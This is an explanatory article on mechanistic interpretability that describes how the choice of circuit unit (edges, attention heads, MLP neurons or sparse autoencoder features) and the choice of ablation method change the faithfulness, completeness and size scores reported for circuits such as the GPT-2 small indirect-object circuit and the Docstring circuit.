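# How the unit of a circuit (edge, head, neuron or sparse feature) changes its faithfulness and size scores

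## What a circuit is made of and how it is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of it is a search for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or making a verb agree with its subject. If they are right, people can understand that behaviour by studying a few dozen pieces of the network instead of thousands.

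Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it, running the network on examples of the task and measuring what share of the network's original performance remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness. Researchers also want the circuit to be small, because a circuit containing the whole network would always get a perfect faithfulness score.

A circuit's faithfulness and size scores both depend on its unit, or granularity, which is the smallest piece the circuit can include or leave out. In language models, researchers have built circuits from whole attention heads, connections between heads, single neurons, and "features" extracted with a second, separately trained network. Two teams can study the same behaviour in the same model and agree about how the model works, yet report circuits with very different scores and sizes because they chose different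 units.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads, usually several in parallel, carry information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a linear step produces the logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

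Most circuit research relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every head and every MLP block reads its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream is only the sum of the original token embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Textbook accounts join the outputs of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiply it by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately, multiplying its output by its own slice of the matrix, and adding the results, so each head can be treated as a separate component.

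These additions let us treat the model as a graph. The input to a head in layer 10 is a sum that includes the output of each head in layer 2, so we can draw an edge directly from the earlier head to the later one, even though seven layers lie between them. The nodes of the graph are the input embedding, the heads, the MLP blocks and the final output, and an edge runs from each node to every node downstream of it. Before a component takes the sum as input, layer normalisation rescales it by a factor that depends on all the terms, so the terms are separate only up to that common factor. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph that connects the inputs to the logits.

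A head also computes a query, a key and a value from the stream, each with its own weights. The query and key together determine how much each token attends to each other token, and the value is the content that the head moves. An earlier node may matter to a head's query but not to its value, so many researchers draw three edges from the node to the head, one each for the query, key and value, while others draw a single edge.

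### The units

The coarsest unit in common use is the component, which is a whole attention head or MLP block. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built the best-known language-model circuit from attention heads in GPT-2 small. They left all the MLP blocks running when they tested the circuit but did not count them towards its size. The model does need these blocks. It could no longer do the task when the researchers knocked out every MLP block after the first layer in a preliminary experiment. A list of a circuit's units is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which uncounted parts were left running.

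A circuit made of nodes specifies which components take part, while one made of edges also specifies which component's output reaches which other component. An edge circuit can therefore keep the connection from a head to the final output while dropping the one from the same head to an MLP block two layers up.

An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to that vector's entries, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, which returns it to the width of the residual stream. An MLP neuron is one entry of the longer vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses "neuron" in this sense.

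*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) use "neuron" differently, for a single dimension of any hidden vector, such as the output of an MLP block or the residual stream, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. "Hidden-vector coordinate" is a safer name for this unit, because it differs from an MLP neuron in two ways. First, the numbers differ, since transformer MLP blocks typically have four times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Second, an MLP neuron has a claim to be a natural piece of the model, because the nonlinearity acts along its axis, while a coordinate of the residual stream has a weaker claim. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different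 coordinates. Some single coordinates are meaningful in practice, although in theory this symmetry should leave them with no particular meaning. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately.

Neurons of either kind are often hard to interpret. The common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to store them in overlapping directions, which leaves one neuron responding to several unrelated things. Features are an attempt to pull these directions apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

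$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here each v_i is a fixed direction, f_i(x) is the strength with which it is present in x, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the other terms do not reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many nonzero strengths at once. Each pair of a direction and its strength is a latent, which counts as one feature. There are many more features than the vector has dimensions (64 times as many in the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues), but few are active at a time. The autoencoders that Li and Subramani use have 16,384 features per layer, of which roughly 100 are active on an average token. Some later work takes its features from transcoders, which are similar models trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

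Without the leftover ε(x), the features would not add up to the model, so Marks and colleagues include it in the graph as one more node, the error node. In their autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the errors hold 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations. In the ones that Li and Subramani spliced into Google's Gemma-2-2B, the unexplained share runs from 6% at the first layer to 53% at a late one. An error node is also a vector, with as many numbers in it as the activation it corrects, while a feature's strength is a single number. Marks and colleagues say that such a node cannot be fairly compared with a neuron. In their tests, removing the error nodes of the residual stream badly damages the model, and *RelP* (2025) reports the same result with another way of choosing the circuit. Features and error nodes should therefore be counted separately.

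### How many units a model has

The number of units in a model grows quickly as the units get finer. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with 8 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, or 234 components. Each MLP block has 9,216 neurons, so the model has 239,616 MLP neurons, 1,024 times the number of components. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for this model, includes a set with one autoencoder for the residual stream after each layer. Each autoencoder in this set has 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. The feature count depends more on the autoencoders than on Gemma. A wider set in the same collection, with 65,536 features per layer, has 1,703,936 features.

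A circuit described as "1% of the model" contains about two components, 2,400 MLP neurons or 4,300 features (17,000 with the wider autoencoders), depending on the unit.

As units get smaller, the number of possible edges grows even faster than the number of nodes. Gemma-2-2B would have about 27.6 billion edges if every pair of MLP neurons in different layers were connected. Researchers who work with small units therefore usually choose nodes first. Li and Subramani choose only nodes and include every edge between them, while Marks and colleagues discard the weak nodes and then score the edges among the rest.

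GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, with 12 heads each. Its full graph of components is still manageable, and most of the edge circuits in the literature are subgraphs of it. The graph has 158 nodes: the input, 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the output. Hanna and colleagues report 32,491 edges, a total that follows from the architecture when each head has separate query, key and value inputs.

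- A head in layer L can receive from the input and from the 13 components (12 heads and an MLP block) of each earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13L sources. Over the 12 layers that sums to 870. Each layer has 12 heads with 3 inputs each, so the edges into heads number 36 × 870 = 31,320.
- An MLP block comes after the heads of its own layer and can receive from them as well, which makes 13 + 13L sources. The sum over the layers is 1,014.
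- The output receives from the input and all 156 components, which adds 157.

The graph has 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 edges. More than 96% of them end at a head, and there are this many edges into heads only because the graph triples them.

Other papers define the graph of the same model differently. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small. This equals 870 + 1,014 + 157, the total if all the heads in a layer share a single input. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 156 nodes and 10,296 edges, which matches a graph with one edge into each head from every head and MLP block in earlier layers, and no input or output node. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) keeps the three inputs per head but gives every node a separate copy at each token position, so the graph's size depends on the length of the prompt.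 The graph averages about 593,000 edges on one set of short sentences.

These counts are all correct, but a circuit's size can be interpreted only relative to the graph used to count it. *Circuit Condensation* reports a circuit of 58 edges for one task, or 2.8% of the graph's 2,041 edges, in a copy of GPT-2 small that received extra training to concentrate the behaviour. If each edge into a layer's attention stands for 36 edges of the finer graph, the same circuit could have between 58 and 2,088 edges there, or 0.2% to 6.4% of the total. Percentages also depend on the size of the model. In the same experiments, the median share of edges kept falls from 7.5% in GPT-2 small to 0.37% in Qwen3-4B, which has 22 times as many candidate edges, although the circuits have about the same number of edges in both models.

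### Switching units off

Ablation means overwriting an activation so that it no longer carries its information. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that go into any ablation experiment, including the unit and the value that replaces the activation.

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and removing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and turned to mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. Their task sentences look like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their reference sentences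 follow the same templates with three unrelated names, so the average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name appeared twice. Resample ablation, which many papers call activation patching, replaces the activation with its value on one other input, called the corrupted input. For the sentence above, the corrupted input might change the second "John" to "Sally".

Mean and resample ablation remove only what differs between inputs, which can decide whether a unit belongs to a circuit. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler rather than from training, so its true algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of x's among the characters so far. The head at the end of one edge from the input uses only the token positions that the edge supplies. Zero ablation of that edge destroys the positions and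 the model fails, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones from another input, so nothing changes. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only if one counts keeping track of position as part of the task.

A separate matter is how far the replacement value spreads. In node ablation, the experimenter overwrites the node's output itself, and every later node receives the altered value. In edge ablation, only one later node does. All the others go on receiving the node's actual output. Hanna and colleagues write the intervention as a rule for the input of each node v:

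$$\text{input to } v = \sum_{u \to v} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

The sum runs over all edges into v. The switch i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The term z'_u is the output of u on the corrupted input, and z_u is its output during the current, partly ablated run. z_u can differ from the output of u on an ordinary clean run because u's own inputs may be partly corrupted. Setting every switch to 1 gives an ordinary run on the clean input, and setting every switch to 0 reproduces the run on the corrupted input.

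One can go further and ablate whole paths from input to output, one at a time. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is infeasible for most models.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Scoring a circuit requires a measure of how well a model does the task. Most studies use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for the full GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

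Write m(M) for the score of the full model, m(C) for the score when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, and m(∅) for the score of the empty circuit, with everything ablated. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

and Mueller and colleagues adopted the same formula for their benchmark. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated. A value of 1, or 100%, means that it scores exactly as the full model does. Hanna and colleagues write the formula in other symbols, with the full model's score on the corrupted input in place of m(∅), and under resample ablation of all edges the two are the same thing. Some earlier work simply divides m(C) by m(M). That agrees with the formula when the empty circuit scores zero and flatters the circuit when the empty circuit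 scores above zero.

The formula can give a result below 0% or above 100%. Some parts of a model make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that omits them can score above 100%. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help performance, and finding all the parts that affect it, including harmful ones. A score of 133% is better than 100% under the first goal, but under the second it is an error of 33 points, as bad as 67%.

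A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful, yet it describes half of the machinery. The missing half shows up when one ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. Completeness, as Marks and colleagues measure it, is the faithfulness formula applied to the complement M∖C:

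$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The ideal score here is 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit can do the task. In the example with two mechanisms, the score is 100%, and only a higher score would be worse.

The original criterion, from Wang and colleagues, was stricter. It required that for every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K and the model without K score about the same. The formula above tests only the case where K is the whole circuit, which compares the empty circuit with the complement. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so testing them all is impossible for all but very small circuits, and even testing a sample takes a lot of computation. Hanna and colleagues wanted to establish that their circuits were complete but did not, and they cited the computation required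 and the lack of any sensible way to choose the random ablations. In their view, many different circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is both faithful and complete should be close to unique.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary nodes. Removing each node in turn and looking for a drop does not test this reliably when there are backups. If the circuit contains both of the duplicate mechanisms, removing a node from one changes nothing, because the other takes over. Wang and colleagues therefore require only that for each node v there be some set K of other nodes such that, once K is removed, removing v makes a clear difference. For a node in one mechanism, K is the other mechanism. Finding a suitable K for every node took manual analysis, which would be impractical for a circuit of two thousand neurons. Most later papers instead report a plain count of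 units. Mueller and colleagues use a weighted count of edges, so that circuits made of different units can be compared on the same scale.

Before any of this scoring, someone has to choose the circuit. The direct way is to ablate each unit alone and record the effect, but with 32,491 edges that is slow, and in larger models it is hopeless. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. The basic estimate for a unit with activation a is

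$$(a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

that is, how far the activation would move, times how sensitive the score is to it. For an edge, the gradient is the one at the input of the receiving node. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every unit. It goes wrong where the gradient happens to be flat at the clean input, and the common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one.

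### One small network, every unit

A network with two components is enough to show how the unit alone moves the score. Its input is a single number s, which is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The components and the output are

A = 2s  
B = 2s − 0.5A  
output = A + B

On the clean input, A is 2, B is 2 − 1 = 1, and the output is 3. On the corrupted input, everything is 0. The ablations below are resample ablations, which set an ablated piece to its corrupted value of 0, so zero ablation would give the same results. The empty circuit scores 0, and faithfulness is the output divided by 3. A adds 2 to the output directly and also lowers B by 1.

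| Unit | What the circuit keeps | A | B | Output | Faithfulness | Completeness (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Component | A and B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Edge | every edge except A to B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 133% | 0% |
| MLP neuron | B and the larger of A's two neurons | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 92% | 17% |
| Feature | B and A's feature, no error node | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 97% | 7% |
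| Feature | B, A's feature and its error node | 2 | 1 | 3 | 100% | 0% |

With A alone, B drops to 0 and the output is 2. The complement, B alone, also gives 2, because B rises from 1 to 2 when A no longer suppresses it. Each component alone recovers two thirds of the full output of 3, so shares of this kind do not add up to 100%.

Suppose a researcher finds components A and B and the edges that connect each to the input and the output, but misses the edge from A to B. A node test does not detect the missing edge. It ablates neither A nor B, so B receives A's real output and faithfulness is 100%. In an edge test of the same two components, B receives A's corrupted value of 0 over the missing edge, so B is 2 − 0 = 2, the output is 4, and faithfulness is 4/3, or 133%. The completeness score does not reveal the missing edge either. The complement contains only the edge from A to B, which carries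 0 because A receives the corrupted input, so the complement scores 0.

For the next row, let A be an MLP block with two neurons, one contributing 1.5s and the other 0.5s. In a circuit of B and the larger neuron, A is 1.5 and B is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Leaving out the smaller neuron lowers A by a quarter but the output by only a twelfth, because B makes up half of what A loses. This circuit can't be built from whole components, since it includes only part of A.

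Hidden-vector coordinates can give the same 92% or a different score, depending on the axes. Suppose the vector that A writes has coordinates (1.5s, 0.5s) and later nodes read their sum. Keeping B and the first coordinate gives 92% again. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, and the reading weights with them, doesn't change what the network computes. The new coordinates are about 1.41s and 0.71s, but the rotated weights multiply the first by 1.41 and the second by 0. The first coordinate therefore carries all of A's contribution, and keeping it with B gives 100%.

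In the last two rows, an autoencoder has learned one feature that reconstructs 1.8 of A's 2, and the remaining 0.2 is the error. Without the error node, A is 1.8, B is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the circuit scores 97%. With it, the score returns to 100%, because the feature and error add up to A by definition. The 3-point shortfall measures the autoencoder's reconstruction, not whether the circuit has the right parts. Some experimenters never ablate the error. Li and Subramani, for example, compute it on the clean input and hold it fixed while they ablate features, so any information in the error remains present in all of their feature tests.

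The choice of unit affects the search for a circuit as well as the test. Ablating A alone lowers the output by 1, which combines a loss of 2 through the edge from A to the output and a gain of 1 through the edge from A to B. Ranking nodes therefore gives A a middling score, while ranking edges puts its edge to the output at the top, tied with the edge from the input to B at an effect of 2 each. A circuit of just those two edges scores 0%, because A receives nothing from the clean input and B sends nothing to the output. The same thing happens in real models. Hanna and colleagues remove from a circuit any node that has no incoming or no outgoing edges left. When they used the basic gradient estimate to choose 100 or 200 edges of GPT-2 small for subject–verb agreement, this pruning left no circuit.

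## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, tested by node and by edge

The toy network scored 133% when its circuit lacked one edge. The best-known circuit in a language model, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, can also score above 100%. They drew it as attention heads joined by edges but tested it by ablating heads, and it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the typical score was well above 100%.

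### The task and the 26 heads

Completing sentences like the one about Mary and John is called indirect object identification (IOI). The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, and the wrong one, "John", is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The names follow the pattern ABBA or BABA, where the last A is the answer. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences.

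The researchers found the circuit edge by edge, working backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. To test whether head 7.3 (layer 7, head 3) directly affects what head 9.9 attends to, for example, they run the model on an ordinary sentence but replace the output of 7.3 with its output on a reference sentence containing three unrelated names. They freeze all other heads at their original outputs, so the change can reach 9.9 only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks in between. They then record the query that 9.9 now computes, insert it into a fresh run and let everything downstream recompute. If the logit difference falls sharply, the connection from 7.3 to 9.9 carries information that the task needs.

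The search produced 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Token where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | the one after the first "John" | record which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | signal the repeat by another route, using the previous-token heads |
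| S-inhibition | 4 | the last token | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the last token | take over if the name movers fail |

Direct evidence supports some of these roles. When the researchers passed name vectors through each name mover's weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Scrambling the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position signal instead lowered it from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name.

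The researchers were surprised that ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads, called backup heads, had taken over the name movers' function. The researchers added to the circuit the eight backup heads with the largest effects, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

The graph excludes the MLP blocks as nodes because only attention heads move information between token positions, and the task mostly consists of moving a name. Ablating any one MLP block after the first made little difference, although ablating all of them together changed the logit difference to −1.1. The MLP blocks count as part of the connections between heads, so an edge from one head to another includes every route through the MLP blocks between them.

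The circuit's size depends on the unit it is measured by. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each token position, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the model.

### The original tests

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by mean-ablating every head outside the circuit, and every circuit head at positions where the circuit does not use it. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, leaving 87%. The paper's appendix lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit at the start of the minimality tests, which would be 74%, so the score varied between experiments within the study.

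A naive circuit with 13 heads was more faithful than the more complete one. It left out the negative and backup name movers and the less clear-cut induction and duplicate-token heads, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. Anyone judging by faithfulness and size alone would have picked the naive circuit, although it omits two heads that strongly affect the output.

The completeness test was meant to detect such omissions. When the researchers removed the same random set of heads, or one whole group, from both circuit and model, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the naive circuit did not. They then searched greedily for the most damaging sets, some of which produced a gap between circuit and model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation, and both circuits did about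 equally badly on them.

To test minimality, the researchers removed each head after first removing a chosen set of other heads. For every head, they found a set that made its removal change the score by at least 1% of the full logit difference, though some changes were barely larger than that. For example, with all the name movers and negative heads already removed, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

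*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. This can happen because the completeness test removes only heads that belong to the circuit, so there are fewer sets of heads to test in a smaller circuit. The paper also gives examples of circuits that pass all three formal criteria but contain smaller circuits that also pass them.

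### Six choices in one experiment

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found seven different combinations of their six choices.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLP blocks; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; features | heads |
| Type of component | nodes, edges or whole paths | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, resample or random noise | mean |
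| Token positions | all, or those the circuit specifies | those specified |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | corrupt a clean run |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside |

The last two choices affect whether clean information stays inside the circuit. An experimenter can run the model on the clean sentence and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run it on the corrupted sentence and restore the clean activations inside the circuit. A good circuit should produce the right answer in both experiments. However, the first confines clean information to the circuit, while the second lets it leave the restored heads through edges that are not in the circuit.

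### What changed in the retest

Miller and colleagues tested the same IOI circuit in different ways. Ablating the edges outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores than ablating the nodes outside it. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at the specified token positions, the combination that best matches the original hypothesis. The typical score was close to 150%, so the isolated circuit separated the two names about 1.5 times as strongly as the whole model did.

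Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only in the node tests. Ignoring the circuit's token positions consistently lowered the scores. In node tests with mean ablation, BABA sentences scored higher than ABBA sentences, and scores rose steadily with the number of reference sentences used to compute the mean.

The order of averaging and dividing also affected the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. An alternative is to calculate a percentage for each sentence and average the percentages, which gave substantially higher scores in the retest. For example, suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%, while averaging the percentages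 gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%.

The 87% is not directly comparable with the edge test's median. The 87% is a ratio of averages, while the median is taken over percentages for single sentences, so the gap between them reflects both the change of unit and the change in calculation. The node and edge tests within the retest used the same calculation, so they can be compared fairly, and their scores differ in the same direction.

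Scores also varied widely between sentences. In the node test, the scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can happen when the model barely prefers one name. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. These outliers have little effect on the median, but the wide middle range means that the circuit differs from the model on many individual sentences, even though it resembles the model on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the worst cases by comparing the full output distributions of the circuit and the model under resample ablation. It found that the IOI circuit behaved unlike the model on some ordinary sentences from the task.

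### Why a circuit can score above 100%

GPT-2 small contains parts that push its output towards the wrong name, and ablating them can raise a circuit's score above 100%. When Wang and colleagues removed both negative name mover heads from their circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports the same effect in circuits made of neurons.

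The negative name movers belong to the 26-head circuit, however, so their absence cannot explain the overshoot in the edge test. A more likely cause is that the edge test cuts off some of their input. Wang and colleagues observed that after the name movers were ablated, the negative heads lowered the right name's logit less, and one began to raise it. This suggests that the negative heads depend on the name movers' output. The published circuit has no edge from the name movers to the negative name movers, so an edge test would cut that connection and a node test would keep it. Miller and colleagues measured the overshoot but did not trace it to particular edges, so this explanation is an inference. Layer normalisation could also contribute. If ablation shrinks the residual stream, the normalisation scales up what is left, including the name movers' output.

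A more recent paper, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), shows that parts of the model outside the circuit do push towards the wrong name on at least some sentences. It examined the sentences GPT-2 small gets wrong, which are fewer than 1% of the total. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right answer.

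The researchers then searched for heads to add. With 63 more combinations of a head and a token position, the circuit reproduced 75% of the errors on a fresh set of sentences, up from 14%. Its agreement on the sentences the model got right fell by 0.4 points. Random additions of the same structure reached a median of 29%. One route they traced starts in five first-layer heads acting on the correct name. Restoring the output of these heads made the name movers retrieve that name less and the negative name movers retrieve it more. This is causal evidence that the original circuit lacked some suppression, but it concerns missing nodes on unusual sentences and does not identify the missing edges behind the median score in the edge test.

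Whatever the cause, a score of 150% counts against the circuit as an explanation of GPT-2 small, because it is further from the full model's 100% than a score of 87% is. A pass mark with only a lower limit misses this error. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), for example, counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. It reports values above 100% as overshoot, so readers can apply an upper limit themselves.

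### The Docstring circuit

Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise on a circuit from a much smaller transformer, which has four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. The model reads a Python function whose documentation, or docstring, describes the arguments in order, and has to predict the next argument's name. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, traced the heads involved and warned that their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. Their circuit, like the IOI circuit, specified edges and token positions, but they tested it by patching whole heads at all positions.

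For the Docstring circuit, the score is the share of prompts on which the right argument name gets the highest logit. In the edge tests, it was much higher with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more after an edge test with mean ablation, and significantly less after one with resample ablation. The Docstring result therefore does not repeat the IOI pattern, in which moving from nodes to edges raised the score.

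Resample ablation can be the harsher test because it both removes information and inserts information from another prompt. A third circuit in the same study identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resample-ablating it gave 0%, because the inserted activations came from an athlete in a different sport. The corrupted Docstring prompts contain other argument names, which could mislead the model in the same way.

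Token positions also had a large effect, in the opposite direction to IOI. Restricting the Docstring circuit to its stated positions gave low scores, which suggests that it performs substantial computation at other positions. This result depends partly on how the retesters interpreted the circuit. According to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for the software used in the retest, the original account left some positions unspecified, and the developer filled the gaps by including a whole range of tokens.

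### The same circuits in 2026

Zhang and colleagues retested both circuits on new prompts and compared them with edge circuits found by search algorithms. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradient descent, and EAP-IG picks edges using integrated gradients. In the last column of the table, ablation replaces each component with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

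| Task and circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Trained constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, original | 26 heads | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 148.6% | 100.2% | 97.1% |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 98.7% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Docstring, original | 8 heads | 101.7% | 76.5% | 99.8% |
| Docstring, ACDC | 52 edges | 99.0% | 86.6% | 89.8% |
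| Docstring, ACDC | 129 edges | 72.9% | 91.8% | 100.6% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 65.1% | 84.2% | 104.3% |

Unlike the original 87%, these scores are calculated by subtracting the empty circuit's score. The reference sentences also differ, so the 95.6% for the 26 heads is not an exact repeat of the original measurement.

All four IOI circuits score higher under mean ablation than under resample ablation, as in the 2024 retest. For Docstring, the 8-head and 52-edge circuits also score higher under mean ablation, but the two larger edge circuits score higher under resample ablation. No standard correction can therefore convert a score under one kind of ablation into a score under the other. The trained constants give a narrower range of scores, partly because the researchers fitted them separately to each circuit.

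A circuit's faithfulness score can depend closely on the conditions under which researchers chose the circuit. Zhang and colleagues chose the size of the Edge Pruning circuit by its faithfulness under resample ablation, where it scores almost exactly 100%. Under mean ablation, the same edges score 148.6%. This confirms that edge circuits for IOI can score well above 100%, but it does not replicate the comparison by Miller's group, because the edge circuits in the table are different circuits from Wang's rather than the same circuit tested in another way.

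### Should edges be tested as edges?

Miller and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers who specify a circuit by its edges should test it with edge ablations, and those who specify token positions should test it at those positions.

The argument for the rule is strong because, as in the toy network, a node test cannot detect a wrong diagram. If each head can feed every head in a later layer, there are 295 possible connections among the 26 heads, and a node test leaves them all in place. In the published account, previous-token heads feed induction heads, induction and duplicate-token heads feed S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads feed the three kinds of name mover. Even if every head in one group feeds every head in the next, that is only 88 connections. The 87% is evidence for the list of heads, but it does not show which of the 295 connections matter. The node test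 is still the right one for someone who claims only that these heads, however connected, do most of the task.

A study of a different task supports the rule, but with an error in the opposite direction. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 edge circuits from five Pythia models on a task that required copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They tested each circuit once with only its selected edges intact, and once with every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, so the extra edges helped the copying circuits. In the IOI circuit, the extra edges kept by the node test seem to have lowered the score. A node test can therefore make an edge circuit look better or worse than it is, and only an edge test can show which. The two studies also used different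 metrics. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it would not have shown an overshoot if a copying circuit was far too confident in the right token.

The rule does not specify what counts as an edge. In the IOI circuit, the MLP blocks are treated as part of the path from head to head, while in the usual graph of GPT-2 small each block is a node with its own edges. The original diagram does not show which edges into and out of the MLP blocks to keep, so anyone testing the circuit in that graph has to decide.

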